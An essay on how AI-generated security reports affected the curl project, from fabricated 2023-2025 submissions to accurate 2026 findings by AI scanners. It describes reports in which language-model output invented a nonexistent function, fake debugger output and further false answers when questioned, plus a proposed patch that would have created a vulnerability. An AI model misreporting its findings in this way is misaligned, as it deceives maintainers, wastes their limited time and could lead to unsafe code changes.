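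In 2019 curl began paying for confirmed flaws through HackerOne, a website where people report them. This bug bounty offered $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026). By late 2023 some people were sending in whatever a language model told them.

### A function that did not exist

In *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit*, HackerOne user evilginx (2025) reported that a malicious server could corrupt curl's memory by making two streams of data depend on each other. The report included server code, a script to launch the attack, and debugger output showing a crash in the function `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame`.

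According to Stenberg's (2026) slides, *Open Source Security in spite of AI*, the reported function does not exist, the crash does not happen, and the debugger session and the memory contents it displayed were made up. Existence is one of the four parts of a location claim, and because it was false here, the other three could not be true.

A text search can expose an invented name in seconds. In this case the search also had to cover ngtcp2, a separate library that curl can use, because the function's name suggested it was there. Stenberg replied that no function had that name (The New Stack, *Curl Fights a Flood of AI-Generated Bug Reports From HackerOne*, 2025). Security researcher Harry Sintonen, quoted in Gooding's *AI Slop Is Polluting Bug Bounty Platforms with Fake Vulnerability Reports* (2025), said the reporter then referred to older or newer versions of the code and cited saved versions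 that didn't exist. Maintainers need another search to check each answer of this kind.

The report is dated 4 May 2025, and curl published it as invalid that afternoon, but Stenberg still thought he had wasted far too much time on it. One clue was that the debugger output appeared under the words "Expected Output", so it described what a reader should see rather than what had happened on someone's computer.

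The report's subject did not indicate whether its claims were true. About a year later, the project announced a real flaw in how it handles stream dependencies, described in curl's *HTTP/2 stream-dependency tree UAF* (2026). Anyone can confirm this flaw by running the affected code under a tool that detects memory errors.

### A real line with a false description

An earlier report was harder to dismiss. In December 2023, *Buffer Overflow Vulnerability in WebSocket Handling* (hackers_, 2024) linked to line 581 of a specific version of `lib/ws.c`. The line copies text into a fixed amount of memory with `strcpy`, which doesn't check whether the text fits. The report said that no other code checked this either and that an attacker could therefore overwrite neighbouring memory. It suggested using a safer function.

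This report cites a real file and line, so a script that looks up citations would have passed it. But the report's description of the code was false, because an earlier check already limits the length of the text. The phrase "without proper bounds checking" also claims that something is absent, as "nowhere else" does, but it covers less code. To refute it, a reader has to look for a check anywhere in the code leading to that line.

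In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, Stenberg describes reading the code three times in 19 minutes without finding the problem. He then asked the reporter where the overflow would happen, got several more invented answers, and closed the report the same afternoon. He suspected a language model had written the replies but couldn't be sure. Stenberg founded the project and still needed 19 minutes and an exchange of messages to reject the claim, so a newcomer might well have accepted it.

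Similar claims kept arriving. Stenberg's list *AI slop security reports submitted to curl*, published under his username (bagder, 2025), has 36 entries up to November 2025. One of the later ones alleges a buffer overflow at line 1287 of the same file. Some claims are much easier to refute. *Cookie Max-Age Integer Overflow Vulnerability* claims that curl adds two numbers without checking whether the sum is too large, but the lines it quotes contain that check, with the comment "would overflow". It is unclear whether an AI wrote that report.

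### What it cost to reject a report

In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) estimates that each report occupies three or four people for half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. Eight bad reports had arrived in the week before he wrote. Some members of the curl team have only about three hours a week for the project.

In 2025, fewer than 5% of reports described a real vulnerability. At that rate, the team spent at least 30 hours checking reports for each real vulnerability it found, and up to 240 hours if every report took the maximum time. At the earlier rate of about 15%, the range would have been 10 to 80 hours.

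Organisations with less expertise may not do this work. Sintonen believes that some pay the reward because that costs less than hiring someone to check. The New Stack reports that the same evilginx account had earned more than $1,900 from other companies, but those payments may have been for correct reports.

### The end of the bounty and the return of good reports

The project tried several ways of discouraging false reports. It asked people to declare on a form whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Bans had little effect because anyone could open a new account. The bounty ended on 31 January 2026, after paying more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. The project moved its reporting to GitHub, found GitHub's system unsuitable, and returned to HackerOne on 1 March without offering a bounty.

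The reports then improved, and by the spring made-up ones had practically disappeared, although almost every report now involved AI. By late May, more than one report was arriving every day, about double the rate of 2025, and Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* that their quality was far higher than ever before. By November, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly as many as the bounty had produced in almost seven years.

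The published figures can be combined roughly as follows:

| Reports | Confirmed vulnerability | Ordinary bug | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to January 2024 (415 reports) | 15% | 19% | 66% |
| 2025 | under 5% | no figure | no figure |
| 2026 | about 15% | about 43% | about 40% |
| Anthropic's scanner, November 2026 (45 reports) | 11% | 80% | 9% |

The 15% for 2026 comes from daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of one of Stenberg's spring posts, and the 43% covers a longer part of the year, so that row is approximate. The share of confirmed vulnerabilities seems to have only returned to its old level, while the share of reports that identified some real problem rose from about a third to more than half. Counting only confirmed vulnerabilities would therefore miss most of the improvement. Reports counted as "neither" don't all make false statements about the code, since some describe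 it correctly but object to behaviour that the developers intended.

Ending curl's bounty removed a reason to send in nonsense, but it probably doesn't explain the whole change, because the number of reports went up. Maintainers of Linux, Firefox, git and Django reported the same trend in an informal poll, according to daily.dev. Nothing had changed for them when curl stopped paying. Better models and better tools around them are the more likely cause of the good reports.

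Good reports also take work to check. The team accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026 so that its members could rest. Since 26 October it has handled all but the most serious reports in public, partly because it hopes outsiders will help check them.

### Correct claims about more complicated code

In May 2025 Stenberg said that the curl project had not yet seen a valid security report made with AI help. By February 2026 it had fixed more than 100 bugs that AI tools had found. Some of these tools detected places where a comment contradicted the code beside it, or where curl's code relied on a wrong assumption about what another library would return. Aisle, a company whose engineers use AI to search for flaws, accounts for 35 published curl vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person.

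The most serious report of 2026 came from Luna Tong at Anthropic, who used the company's scanning service for open-source projects. The claim was about the order in which several parts of curl run:

1. A program uploads a file, and the server pauses the upload and then cancels it.
2. curl ends the transfer but keeps a reference to the memory that described it.
3. The program frees that memory.
4. While shutting down, curl uses the old reference, by which time the server may have filled the same memory with data of its own.

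Under rare conditions, the server could then run its own code on the user's machine. Every step was correct, and the report included a package with everything needed to reproduce the attack. The team received the report on 15 September and confirmed the flaw within hours. The fix came out on 14 October, in a release that Stenberg announced two weeks ahead of schedule in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026).

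The invented HTTP/3 report also described a chain of events ending in a crash, and it was worded at least as confidently as Tong's. Tong's evidence was more useful because maintainers could run it and see the result for themselves. Detailed evidence that nobody can run is much weaker, because a language model can write plausible debugger output as easily as a plausible function name.

However, a reproduction has to run the code that the report is about. One reporter withdrew a claim about curl's handling of cookies after admitting that the attached program never ran curl's code. Even a genuine reproduction shows only that the fault can occur. Stenberg complains of reports that depend on combinations of settings no real program would use. These resemble location claims that don't hold once the code is deployed.

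The importance of a careful submitter is now less clear. The project's rules from May 2025 tell people to verify an AI's findings and then describe the problem in their own words, and Stenberg credits Aisle's results partly to its skilled staff. But by autumn 2026 some people were leaving everything to the AI, including the correspondence, and made-up reports were still rare. An agent that reproduces a problem before reporting it may now do much of the checking a person used to do. The models, the evidence and the submitters all changed over the same two years, so curl's experience can't show the separate effect of each.

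### Forty-five claims in one email

On 5 November 2026 an automated email from Anthropic's scanner listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities in curl, most with a way to reproduce them and many with a proposed fix. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team went through them all and found that five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs. In the remaining case, the existing code was correct and the proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to remove.

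Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) described a real problem, and most of the errors were about how serious it was. This is a much better record than the HTTP/3 report would suggest. The 91% figure is not an accuracy rate for AI statements about code in general, because the scanner presumably discarded weaker findings before sending the email, and curl is unusually well documented.

The older reports are even less suitable for estimating how often AI is wrong. Stenberg's list contains only reports that the team recognised as AI-written nonsense, and nobody knows how many people asked a model about curl, checked the answer and sent nothing. Curl also attracted more of these reports than most projects. HackerOne's figures show reports to curl rising sharply while those to similar projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, stayed flat or fell slightly. The 36 entries prove that such errors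 happen, and Stenberg's estimates show how much effort it takes to catch them, but neither gives an error rate.

The reports also reveal little about omissions, because people write to a project about flaws they think they have found, but one comparison gives a hint. Stenberg (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos model analysed 178,000 lines of curl in May 2026, and that the scan led to one confirmed, minor vulnerability. By 12 June the project had eighteen vulnerabilities waiting to be announced, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. Most of the code had probably not changed in those five weeks, so the scan must have missed many of them. The scan was not presented as exhaustive, but someone who saw a single finding could easily have concluded that little else was wrong.

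Outsiders now check curl's fixes for the same kind of gap. As soon as the project announces a vulnerability, many people use AI tools to search for similar mistakes nearby or cases the fix missed. This puts into practice the debate described earlier, in which an opponent has to name only one missed place. It works for curl because the code is public and finding a flaw earns recognition, but a company's private code doesn't have these outside checkers.

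### From a false claim to a faulty change

None of these false AI statements caused a failure in production. The curl team rejected the false claims before anyone acted on them. The backwards report came closest because it included a patch that would have made the program less safe. A maintainer who knew the code saw that, but an engineer who had joined the week before might have applied the patch.

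A false report sent to urllib3, a Python library for web requests, could have had a similar result. A scanning tool flagged the library as using SSLv2, an obsolete and insecure way of encrypting connections. The library mentions SSLv2 only to switch it off, so someone who deleted the mention in response to the report could have switched it back on.

An incident report would be evidence that a false belief about code structure caused a production failure only if it included the AI's statement, showed that the statement was false for the version of the code in use, and showed that someone made the faulty change because of it. Saying that an AI wrote the change isn't enough, because a model can find the right function and still edit it badly. The password-reset error might never lead to an incident report, for the same reason it would not lead to a revert.
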